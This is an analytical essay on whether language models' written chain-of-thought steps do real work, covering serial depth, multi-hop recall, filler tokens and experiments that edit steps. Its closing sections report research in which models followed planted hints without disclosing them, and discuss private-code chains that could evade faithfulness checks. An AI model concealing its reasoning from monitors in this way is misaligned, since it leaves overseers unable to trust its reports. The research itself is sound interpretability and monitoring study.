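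Multiplication lies outside AC0, the limit for networks with constant precision, because a digit of a product can depend on an exact count. For example, the middle digit of 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221 is 3, the number of 1s in 1011. A circuit that could multiply could therefore compute parity, which AC0 circuits can't do. As with parity, though, the obstacle is keeping an exact total rather than doing many steps in sequence, and it need not matter for numbers of ordinary length.

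Repeated squaring is a better test. A constant-depth circuit can square a number and take the remainder, but there is no known general shortcut for a long chain of these steps. Problems that use the same divisor also contain numbers of about the same length, so an experimenter can make the chain longer without making each step harder.

The fixed number is hard to choose. With 77, the sequence that starts at 5 soon falls into a cycle of four numbers, so a model that had learned the cycle could find the millionth term immediately. A 2,048-bit number would rule out such shortcuts, but it has more than 600 digits, and a model might fail at the first squaring, which would not be evidence about serial depth. A useful test needs numbers small enough for the model to square reliably in one pass and large enough that it can't have memorized the cycles. Li and colleagues' primes below 1,000 are probably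 too small to rule out memorization.

### Models that learn to drop their steps

In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber showed that a network can fail at multiplication even when it has enough layers. They used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. When they trained it in the ordinary way, on problems and their answers, it could not learn to multiply numbers of more than four digits. They then tried a different method:

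1. Train the model to write out all the steps of the multiplication before the answer.
2. Delete the first few tokens of the steps from the training examples and continue training.
3. Keep deleting tokens in this way until only the answer is left.

After this training, the model multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy without writing any steps. It had the same number of layers throughout, so its earlier failures came from how it was trained. It needed written steps only while it was learning to multiply. The same method brought Mistral 7B, a larger model, above 50 percent on GSM8K without written steps.

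In 2025, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues studied why ordinary training doesn't produce this solution. They trained two-layer models to multiply four-digit numbers. The model whose written steps they gradually removed learned the task perfectly. Ordinary training gave less than 1 percent accuracy, and increasing the number of layers to 12 did not help.

The last digit of 4,827 × 6,359 depends only on the 7 and the 9, since 7 × 9 = 63 ends in 3, but a digit in the middle depends on almost every digit of both numbers. The ordinary model learned the digits near the ends and then got stuck, because learning only some of the connections needed for the middle digits barely reduced its error. The successful model had learned to multiply pairs of digits, store the products at earlier positions and fetch them when needed.

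Bai and colleagues then also trained the ordinary model to predict the running total for each column from its internal vectors. With this extra task, a two-layer model reached 99 percent accuracy without writing any steps.

This finding weakens any argument based on a model's failure. Before Deng's work, an experimenter could have shown that GPT-2 Small fails at five-digit multiplication unless it writes out its steps, and concluded that the task was too deep for it. The finding is less of a problem for the view that the written steps amounted to inference. Bai and colleagues detected running totals in the successful model's vectors, so the model still computed intermediate results but no longer wrote them down.

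### Other reasons for failure

Training could explain these failures instead of depth, and so could the way a model reads numbers. Many models split a long number into tokens of up to three digits, so 48,273 might become "482" and "73". The model then has to work out that the 3 in "73" stands for units while the 2 in "482" stands for hundreds. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that written reasoning sometimes takes tens of thousands of tokens for one calculation. Its remedy is to give each number a single token that encodes the number's binary digits. Small models can then learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly, with no written steps and no extra layers.

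A model may also have enough layers but too little capacity for parallel computation. On the competition problems, Astra's accuracy rose from 77 to about 89 percent when the researchers added 500 meaningless counting tokens after the question. In an ordinary transformer, such tokens allow more parallel computation but not more sequential steps.

An experiment could separate depth from these other causes by changing how long the serial chain is while keeping the amount of work the same. Suppose that a problem gives a starting number $x_0$ and 32 others, $a_1$ to $a_{32}$. In a flat version, the model has to find

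$$x_0 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_{32}^2.$$

In a chained version, it has to find $x_{32}$, where

$$x_i = x_{i-1}^2 + a_i.$$

Both versions need 32 squarings and 32 additions on numbers of the same size. After every operation, the model divides by the same fixed number and keeps the remainder. In the flat version, a network can do all the squarings at once and then add the results in about six rounds. The chained version has no obvious shortcut if the fixed number is large enough.

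If the problem is depth, a model should do well on the flat version and fail on the chained one beyond a certain length, and a network with more layers should handle longer chains. If the model has had too little practice at answering directly, or reads digits badly, it should do poorly on both. It should also do poorly on both if small mistakes accumulate, since both versions offer the same number of chances to make one. The experimenter would also have to train the model to answer the chained version directly, preferably by gradually removing the written steps. Otherwise, a failure on that version alone might mean only that training had not found the solution, as with the middle digits of a product.

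### How close existing studies come

Li and colleagues came closest, because they compared a parallel task with serial ones in networks of different depths. But they trained small models from scratch, each on a single task, and did not try to remove the steps gradually. Kurtulush used real language models, but the problems with more dependent steps also required more work.

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* introduces *LatentMathBench*, a test that isolates serial work better than word problems do. Each problem sets a few variables to small numbers and lists random instructions, such as "b = b − d" and "c = d − b". The model must give the final value of one variable without writing anything. Every instruction is easy, and the difficulty comes from how many there are.

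Astra could handle about four times as many instructions as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4, before its accuracy fell to 50 percent. OpenAI says Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's. If that is right, and if depth alone decided where models fail, Astra should have handled at most about twice as many instructions as GPT-4. So either GPT-4 used its layers poorly, or Astra can answer without working through every instruction.

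The second possibility was at least partly true. On some long lists with a single variable, Astra could predict the result from statistical patterns. Whole-number division makes this easier because it turns many different values into the same small one, which erases the effect of earlier instructions. The test's creator then made two new versions from operations that do not lose information, one with only swaps and one with addition, subtraction and "exclusive or", which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra still managed about three times as many instructions as the others.

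The creator considers the one-variable form of the second version the best test of purely serial calculation. But a network could do it largely in parallel if the numbers have a fixed size. The last binary digit of the variable never depends on the other digits, so a network can follow it through the whole list by counting how often it flips. Once it has the last digit at every point, it can work out every carry into the next digit and follow that digit in the same way. Eight-bit numbers would take about eight rounds of counting, whether the list had 20 instructions or 2,000. Nobody has shown that Astra uses this method, but the operations that blocked the statistical shortcut still allow it, so Astra's results do not establish how many dependent steps it can carry out in one pass.

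## Do models fail at questions that chain several facts?

A multiplication problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but a factual question may require a model to recall one fact before it can identify the next one it needs. "What is the birthplace of the author of *Frankenstein*?" is a two-hop question because the model has to recall that Mary Shelley wrote the book and then that she was born in London. Such questions look like small inferences from premises, and models have long answered them much better when they could write out the middle fact.

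### Two lookups in one pass

A model's weights hold the facts it learned in training. Earlier research suggests that each fact sits mostly in the feed-forward networks of a few neighboring layers, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, explain. To answer the *Frankenstein* question in a single pass, a model would have to do roughly this:

1. Early layers gather "the author of *Frankenstein*" into one vector.
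2. A layer that holds the book's authorship adds something to the vector that stands for Mary Shelley.
3. A later layer that holds her birthplace uses this to add London.

If a model looks up a book's author at layer 20 and an author's birthplace at layer 10, it identifies Mary Shelley too late to look up her birthplace in the same pass. Writing her name solves the problem because the name enters the next pass at the first layer, before the birthplace lookup.

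A correct immediate answer does not show that the model took this route. The model may have seen a sentence about the birthplace of *Frankenstein*'s author in its training text, or it may have guessed London because many English novelists came from there.

### From the compositionality gap to invented facts

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both of the simpler questions inside them. They found a significant gap in several models. Missing knowledge can't explain these failures, but the measure still counts memorized answers and lucky guesses as successes.

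In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues then looked inside the models and found mixed evidence of two-hop reasoning, which varied widely between subjects. Eden Biran and colleagues followed up that year and found that a model often identified the middle fact but did not use it in its later layers. We would expect this if the second fact were stored too early in the network.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test that leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models combined the facts 80 percent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5 percent of the time when it was a year. Both kinds of question chain two facts, so the number of facts cannot explain the difference.

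Nobody can reliably search all of a model's training text, so Balesni and colleagues invented 693 sets of facts, each naming a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four already trained models on these facts: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

For 450 of the sets, the training included both the separate facts and two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers tested the models on two-hop questions about these 243 sets.

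The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without steps, their accuracy was at chance, close to zero. Llama and Qwen also gave the right city about as much probability as an answer taken at random from another question.

#### Whether the order of the layers explains it

If the model stored facts at random depths, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so the wrong order alone could not reduce accuracy to zero. Balesni and colleagues still tested this explanation by training the marriages into the first 12 or so of Llama's 32 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12. Accuracy without written steps stayed at chance. They also trained the model to represent the spouse's name at layer 10 whenever it read a two-hop question. It learned to do this only for the people in its training questions.

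Other ways of presenting the facts worked better, as the results for Llama show.

| Where the two facts came from | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt with ten unrelated sets | Above chance |
| One invented, one real | About 20% |

The same-document result is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing together may link them directly. The last row is much stronger evidence, because no document could have linked the invented person to the answer. For example, the model learned that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. The model knew over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, so it would have scored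 roughly 65 percent if it had always combined what it knew.

Llama had the same 32 layers throughout and every question had two hops, so a lack of layers can't explain why it failed with two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch of formats. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where she comes from. The vector that makes the model write the name may therefore be useless for looking up anything about her. Writing the name turns the output into an input. The researchers don't explain why one real fact is enough to make the difference.

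Models that learned their facts in the ordinary way can answer a chained question by working out the middle fact and using it to reach the answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-hop circuits that do this, along with shortcuts that led to the same answers.

### Rates without written steps in 2026

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used real facts again but combined them in ways that hardly anyone would write down. One example asks which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5 percent of the time. In some tests, the prompt included filler tokens after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300.

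| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8 percent of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing, so the questions were answerable. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimates a bit under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the scores.

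These results settled a prediction by the researcher Leo Gao, who suggested in January 2023 that models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps by 2026. He proposed two test questions. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered correctly 80 percent of the time with filler, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did.

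#### What made the questions hard

Several of Greenblatt's comparisons suggest that the models had enough layers to chain the facts but had trouble recalling them. In a standard transformer, filler tokens add parallel computation but no sequential steps, yet they nearly doubled Gemini's score on three-hop questions. Using better-known facts raised Opus 4's two-hop score from 31 to 52 percent, although the chains were no shorter.

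In the clearest comparison, Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt, giving Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of physics laureates by year, so that it only had to match entries. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions more than 75 percent of the time. When it had to recall the facts, it usually failed at even two hops, scoring below Opus 4, whose best two-hop result was 31 percent.

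Greenblatt also compared chained questions with sums, where a model adds up the answers to several separate questions, such as Lord Byron's age at death and the number of symphonies Bruckner composed. The model can recall these facts in parallel. The comparison resembles the flat and chained arithmetic problems proposed in the previous section, although the two versions did not require exactly the same amount of work. Models did better on the sums than on chains with the same number of facts, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. Chaining facts therefore adds some difficulty, but recalling several at once is already hard.

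#### Longer chains

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle longer chains. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the prompts end with the same steps. The model has to find the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The prompts differ in how many steps come before these.

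| The question starts from | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact, so the drop from 62 to 20 percent suggests that the length of the chain matters in itself. But these figures come from repeated attempts at one question, and the results might differ for another. Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three.

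Subramani suspects that Astra runs its layers more than once, which would help when facts are stored in the wrong order. Suppose again that the book's author is stored at layer 20 and the author's birthplace at layer 10. A model that runs its layers twice can find Mary Shelley in the first loop and London in the second.

A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that each of $k$ facts sits at one random depth. A single run through the layers reaches them in the right order with probability $1/k!$. With two runs, the model can pick up some of the facts in the first and the rest in the second, which raises the probability to $(2^k - k)/k!$. With three facts, two runs fail for only one of the six possible orders, the exact reverse of the right one.

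| Facts in the chain | One run through the layers | Two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |

Doubling the depth could therefore much more than double a model's success on long chains. That would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's. But the calculation is only an illustration, because models may store a fact in several places, the right order did not help Llama with invented facts, and OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra loops its layers.

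*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* includes a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops. Astra got all 1,000 questions right, and GPT-5.5 got 63 percent. The task is one of the tests of abstract reasoning, so the links are probably given in the prompt rather than recalled. If so, Astra shows the same contrast as Opus 4.5 between following links in the prompt and recalling them from memory.

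Models do not acquire even this ability automatically. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) reports on networks trained from scratch, the largest with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The test gives three people's birth years, says which of them each of three other people shares a birth year with, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. Almost every network scored near the one-third expected from guessing among the three years. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50 percent, and they lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of other text accompanied the facts.

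### Why two hops are not an inherently serial problem

A network of fixed depth can look up a fact in a table, and one with twice as many layers can look up two in a row. Any fixed number of lookups needs only a fixed number of layers, so the limits on constant-depth circuits give no reason to expect a transformer to fail at two hops, or at any other fixed number. The unconditional bound on composing functions doesn't explain the failures either, since by Kurtulush's calculation it applies only to impossibly long inputs.

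The theorems become relevant when longer questions can contain longer chains. Suppose five colleagues each send one letter and receive one letter every day. A question might ask who received Monday's letter from Ann, who received Tuesday's letter from that person, and so on for any number of days. Each day's letters match the five senders to five different recipients, so following the chain from Ann is the same as following one of five cups through repeated shuffles. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth can answer every such question in one pass.

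At ordinary lengths, a real model could still avoid writing out the steps by combining the days in pairs, as with the shuffles. Pairing is less practical for facts in a model's memory. With a million people, places and things and a thousand kinds of relation between them, a table of single hops has up to a billion entries, and a table of all two-hop combinations has up to a trillion. A model that answers new two-hop questions from memory probably has to make the lookups one after the other because the larger table would take too much storage, although a fixed network could in principle use one.

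### How much weight the evidence can bear

Failures on multi-hop questions show that particular models needed written steps in practice, because of how they learned the facts and where they stored them. These failures don't support the premise that there are problems no transformer of fixed depth can solve. The practical need also seems temporary, since GPT-4 answered about one in ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions without written steps, and Gemini 3 Pro later answered six in ten.

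The experiments with invented facts help the case for machine inference. In the main experiment, no training document linked Russ to Showing, and without written steps the models gave the right city no more probability than a random one. When the same models wrote that Russ was married to Hay, they usually went on to give the right city. This is good evidence, without any theorem, that the answer was not fixed before the writing began, though only for those models and those questions.

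### When a later model no longer needs the step

Suppose that Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both answer Gao's harder question in writing, and each writes that Euler died at 76, that a cube has six faces, and that element 82 is lead. Opus 4 needed these steps, since it never got the answer without them. Gemini 3 Pro usually didn't need them. If only needed steps can be inferences, then only Opus 4 inferred the answer, even if both models used the written numbers in exactly the same way. A model would then lose the ability to infer an answer in writing as soon as it learned to work it out without writing.

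That is hard to accept. Whether Opus inferred its answer depends on what happened when Opus produced it, and the later release of a better model can't change that. Whether Gemini inferred its answer should likewise depend on how Gemini reached it on that occasion. Someone who can add 76 and 6 mentally, but does it on paper to be safe, still works out the sum on paper.

The defender is therefore better off treating need as evidence of inference, not as part of its definition. If a model needs its written steps, that is a reason to think its answer came from them. But Gemini might have had "lead" ready before it wrote anything, in which case the steps only accompanied the answer. The drawback is that someone then has to test whether changing the steps changes the answer to tell the two cases apart.

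A later model might no longer need written steps to answer Gao's question because it has seen the question and its answer so often in training that it remembers "lead". It would then no longer work out the answer from Euler's age and the number of faces on a cube. But a later model might still find both numbers and add them, as an earlier one did, but without writing the steps down.

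## When a step is needed, does it work through what it says?

When a model writes "Euler died at 76" on the way to an answer, it produces both marks that its later passes can take as input and a statement about Euler. Levy and colleagues call the marks "reasoning tokens", and call them "reasoning text" when they are read as English. The theorems concern only the tokens. If a problem is too serial for one pass, the tokens must carry intermediate results, but the proofs don't require those results to be recognizable to a reader of English. Premise 4 of the argument adds that the tokens carry these results by stating them.

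An experimenter can test this claim by changing a step's meaning and, separately, its wording. In Gao's question about Euler and the cube, changing "76" to "74" should change the answer from lead, element 82, to mercury, element 80. Rewording the step as "Euler was 76 when he died" should not change the answer. If the step is only filler, neither edit should matter. If it is a private code, either edit might change the answer, but not in a way that the step's English meaning predicts.

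### Dots in place of steps

The simplest way to remove a chain's content is to replace it with dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on 3SUM, a task in which the model reads a list of short rows of digits and decides whether any three rows add up to a multiple of ten in every column. For the rows 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both columns (7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3). A list of 12 rows has 220 possible triples.

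The written chain for this task gives the sum of each pair of rows and notes when a third row completes it. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model on ten million problems, half with such chains and half with dots in their place. On lists of 12 three-digit rows, the model always answered correctly when given dots. A model trained to answer immediately scored 66 percent, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six rows, models could learn the task without dots.

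All the dots look the same, but the model can compute a different vector at each one. A layer can add the first and second rows at one dot and the first and third at another. The next layer can check every pair for a matching third row, so at the answer token the model only has to detect whether there was a match at any dot.

The models learned to use the dots only when their training included examples with written pair sums, none of which depends on another. On lists of 14 rows, models trained only with dots scored about 71 percent, no better than models without them. When Pfau and colleagues instead used examples whose later steps depended on earlier results, eight of nine training runs produced models that could not use the dots.

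### What blank tokens cannot do

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved a general limit on what blank tokens such as dots can do. With idealized attention and logarithmic precision, fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 when the question is followed by blank tokens whose number may grow polynomially with the question's length.

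They cannot solve more than that because padding only lengthens the input, which makes the equivalent circuit wider but not deeper.

The harder half of the proof shows that padding is enough for every problem in TC0. Each of these problems can be stated as a logical formula with a fixed number of variables, using phrases such as "for some", "for all" and "for most". For 3SUM, the formula is roughly "for some $i$, $j$ and $k$, rows $i$, $j$ and $k$ add up to zero in every column", where only the last digit of each sum counts. A list of 100 rows gives a million ways to choose $i$, $j$ and $k$, counting repeats, and the construction assigns a blank token to each. The network evaluates the formula for all million choices at once, working from the inside out. It uses one layer for each level of nesting, so the number of layers depends on the formula and not on the length of the list.

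If TC0 and NC1 are different, no polynomial number of dots will let a transformer of fixed depth solve the five-cup problem at every length, but writing one line per instruction will. The model doesn't have to work out what the next dot is, so it can process all the dots at once, and the thousandth dot goes through no more layers of computation than the first. Looping the layers adds depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded transformers whose number of loops grows as $\log^d n$ solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, the class of problems solvable by circuits like those in TC0 but with depth proportional to $\log^d n$.

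The limit also holds if the model writes the dots itself and decides when to stop. A circuit can check every possible stopping point at the same time, because there are only polynomially many. But if the model can choose between dots and dashes, a chain of 100 symbols has $2^{100}$ possible forms, and the model can use them to encode any intermediate result. So in a chain that does serial work, the tokens have to vary with the intermediate results. The proof is the same whether those tokens are dashes, numerals or English sentences.

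### What filler does in large models

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a large model's written reasoning with dots on eight multiple-choice tests and found no gain over answering immediately. Some newer models benefit from such filler without any training to use it. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks tested two large open models on questions whose intermediate values are easy to identify.

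| Task | DeepSeek V3, without / with filler | Kimi K2, without / with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | 54% / 72% | not given |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% / 24% | 27% / 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% / 70% | 69% / 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% / 61% | 18% / 36% |

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. Repeating the question can work as well as filler. Either method raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45 to 51 percent. Repetition may help because tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so in the second copy even the first words of the question can draw on the whole of it.

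The equations look serial. A typical problem might give *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, and ask for 3*da* − 79, so *da* is 81 and the answer is 164. But this takes only a few steps, which can fit within the layers of a single pass. Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values in DeepSeek's vectors by checking which token each vector would predict if it came from the last layer. With or without dots, earlier values appeared in earlier layers and later values in later ones, and the dots spread the same computation over more positions.

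The researchers also copied the stored vectors at 100 dots from one question to a similar one. On the equations, this changed the model's answer about 35 percent of the time, and 6 percent of the time the model gave exactly the other question's answer. So the model was using results stored at the dots, even though the dots themselves stated nothing. A written sentence also gives the model extra positions to compute in, so it may help through what it states, through those positions, or both. Better accuracy with written steps is not enough to show which.

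When DeepSeek wrote out its working for the equations, each value appeared in its vectors just before the model wrote it. This is good evidence that the written numbers matched the values the model was computing. It is weaker evidence that later passes used those written numbers, since a later pass might have recomputed *da* from the equations instead of using the written "81".

### Models trained on the wrong working

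Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tried steps that looked right but belonged to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They produced the steps with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it can reach and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest sum of distance traveled so far and estimated distance left. It records every cell it adds to the list or finishes exploring, so a program can check each line.

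The researchers trained three kinds of model from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The first learned from the correct path alone, the second from the search record followed by the path, and the third from a different maze's search record followed by the correct path. The table shows how often the models found a valid path.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct record | Wrong maze's record |
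|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | not given | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | not given | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on wrong records never wrote a valid one, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct ones, or much better. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes found a valid path after writing an invalid record. In the model trained on mazes with random walls, this became much more common after further training that rewarded correct paths. Its accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56 to 89 percent, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81 to 43 percent. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share rose slightly when it was tested on mazes of the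 same kind.

According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares such tokens to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the particular words hardly matter as long as they bring something useful to mind.

This is a serious problem for any case for machine inference that relies on models needing the written steps in practice. The models trained on mazes without loops solved only 10 percent of them without a search record, but 83 percent after writing an irrelevant record. By that standard they needed the extra tokens, but the tokens did not help by describing the maze.

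Valmeekam and colleagues did not test whether the mazes need serial steps, but their result suggests that the search record, at least, did no serial work. In training, each wrong record came from a randomly chosen maze, so the current maze did not help predict the next line. A model that learned this perfectly would write a record with no information about the current maze. That record would be filler, which can add parallel work but not serial steps.

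Parallel work helps solve a maze. A network can find which cells are two moves apart, then combine those results to find which are four apart, then eight. Ten rounds are enough for any route through 900 cells. The model also writes its answer as a path, one move at a time, so it could do any remaining serial work as it writes the answer. A better test would use a task like repeated squaring, where the answer is a single number. If the squaring is as serial as theorists believe, a long enough chain of irrelevant steps should help no more than dots.

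*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tests steps that did record results, in multiplication and in dynamic programming, which fills in a table by computing each entry from earlier ones. Removing everything from the steps except numbers and symbols made little difference. The researchers then replaced the written numbers with special tokens that each stored a complete number. This worked better than ordinary steps for multiplying five-digit numbers, but worse for the tables, which contained larger numbers. So the models needed the stored values much more than the words around them, and the values did not have to be in ordinary digits. That supports premise 4 if a step's content is the result it records, but not if words such as "therefore" are also supposed to affect the answer.

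### What happens when researchers change the steps

Lanham and colleagues also changed a model's own reasoning. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer. Separately, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The table gives results for five of their eight tests. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over all positions of the cut or mistake.

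| Test | Accuracy without / with steps | Change after a cut | Change after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 28% / 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA, logic questions | 42% / 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 68% / 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag, text completion | 71% / 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 96% / 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The algebra problems fit the argument well, because steps helped most there and the answers depended on them most. The logic questions are an exception, because steps added about one point of accuracy, yet the answers depended on them more than in any other test except algebra. The model got most of these questions wrong with or without steps, and its steps may often have led it from one wrong answer to another. In a separate experiment with addition, adding steps changed the answer more often when the sums were harder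 or the model was smaller.

These figures count any change of answer, even one that does not follow from the altered step. In one algebra problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 percent. After the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in the reasoning step, the model wrote that the result was 6 percent, so its working followed the altered number. But 6 percent was not an option, and the model chose 4.67 percent, although 7.2 percent was slightly closer.

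Rewording the steps left accuracy about the same on almost every test. If the original wording had carried hidden information that helped the model, rewording should have lowered accuracy. The result is reassuring for that model, but written steps barely improved accuracy on most of these tests even before they were reworded.

#### Hints that need working out

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Arav Dhoot compared hints that models could use at once with hints that required some calculation. Emmons and colleagues had run the experiment on Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot repeated it with 11 models from six families. Each model answered 60 multiple-choice questions that it could usually get right, with a hint pointing to a wrong option. A simple hint stated the letter. A complex one might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as letter (X + D) mod 4,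 the remainder when X + D is divided by four. With X = 23 and D = 3, the remainder is 2, so the hint points to C.

When given a simple hint, models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that option with no hint. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points. When models used a complex hint, they wrote out the calculation.

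We would expect this if models have to write out any work they cannot do silently. But Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to work out the complex hints, or less willing to follow them. A second experiment measured how much models needed their steps by comparing how well they decoded hints with and without writing. With written steps, nearly all the models decoded nearly all the hints. Without them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still handle products of large numbers, which most of the other models could not.

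Whether a model needed written steps to decode a hint had little to do with how openly it reported using the hint. For every combination of model and hint, models that followed the hint hid that they had done so less than 30 percent of the time, even when they could have decoded it without writing out the steps. Their visible working was therefore partly a habit, and further training could change it.

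One kind of hint used a chain of calculations. Starting from 3, the model had to multiply by 83, add 15 and keep the remainder after dividing by 97, three times over. This gives 70, 5 and 42, and 42 mod 4 is 2, so the hint again points to C. Longer versions had five or eight rounds. If the number of rounds had been the obstacle, accuracy without written steps should have fallen, but it hardly changed. The calculation is not strictly serial anyway, because two rounds of multiplying and adding can be combined into one. The experiment compares tasks by whether particular models need steps for them in practice, and does not test tasks that need steps in principle.

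### Explaining an answer and producing it

Fazl Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning should count as an explanation of a model's answer only if it is sound, the answer causally depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. To test for dependence, they propose replacing an assertion in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the assertion was irrelevant.

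Written reasoning often leaves out things that affected the answer. When researchers planted an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Models also correct mistakes without saying so. A model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 when it should be 13, and then use 13 to find the perimeter.

Leaving out a hint breaks the third condition, but premise 4 does not require a chain to mention everything that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests takes chains that don't mention a hint and replaces each with three dots. If the answer changes, the original chain counts as faithful. This is a reasonable check that the chain affected the answer, but it is too weak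 for premise 4, because a chain written in a private code would also pass.

The triangle is a more direct challenge, because the model wrote the wrong number but used the right one. A defender of machine inference can reply that the model did not need that step, since it could probably find the side of such a familiar triangle in a single pass. A written step is most likely to matter when the model cannot get the result any other way.

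The reply is stronger for a whole chain than for a single line. Suppose a model is tracking the five cups and an experimenter changes line 3. Line 2 and the third instruction are still in the model's context, so it can recompute the correct line 3 while writing line 4. To test the whole chain, the experimenter would have to erase the earlier orders or change them all to match, then check whether the final order follows from the altered record.

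Even a step that the model needs can affect the answer without working through its English meaning. Korbak and colleagues explain that when developers reward only the final answer, training shapes the written steps much as it shapes the model's internal vectors, only by how much they help. This encourages a model to write down results that it cannot carry any other way, in whatever form works. William Merrill, one of the researchers behind the experiments with dots, told Quanta Magazine that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to be meaningful.

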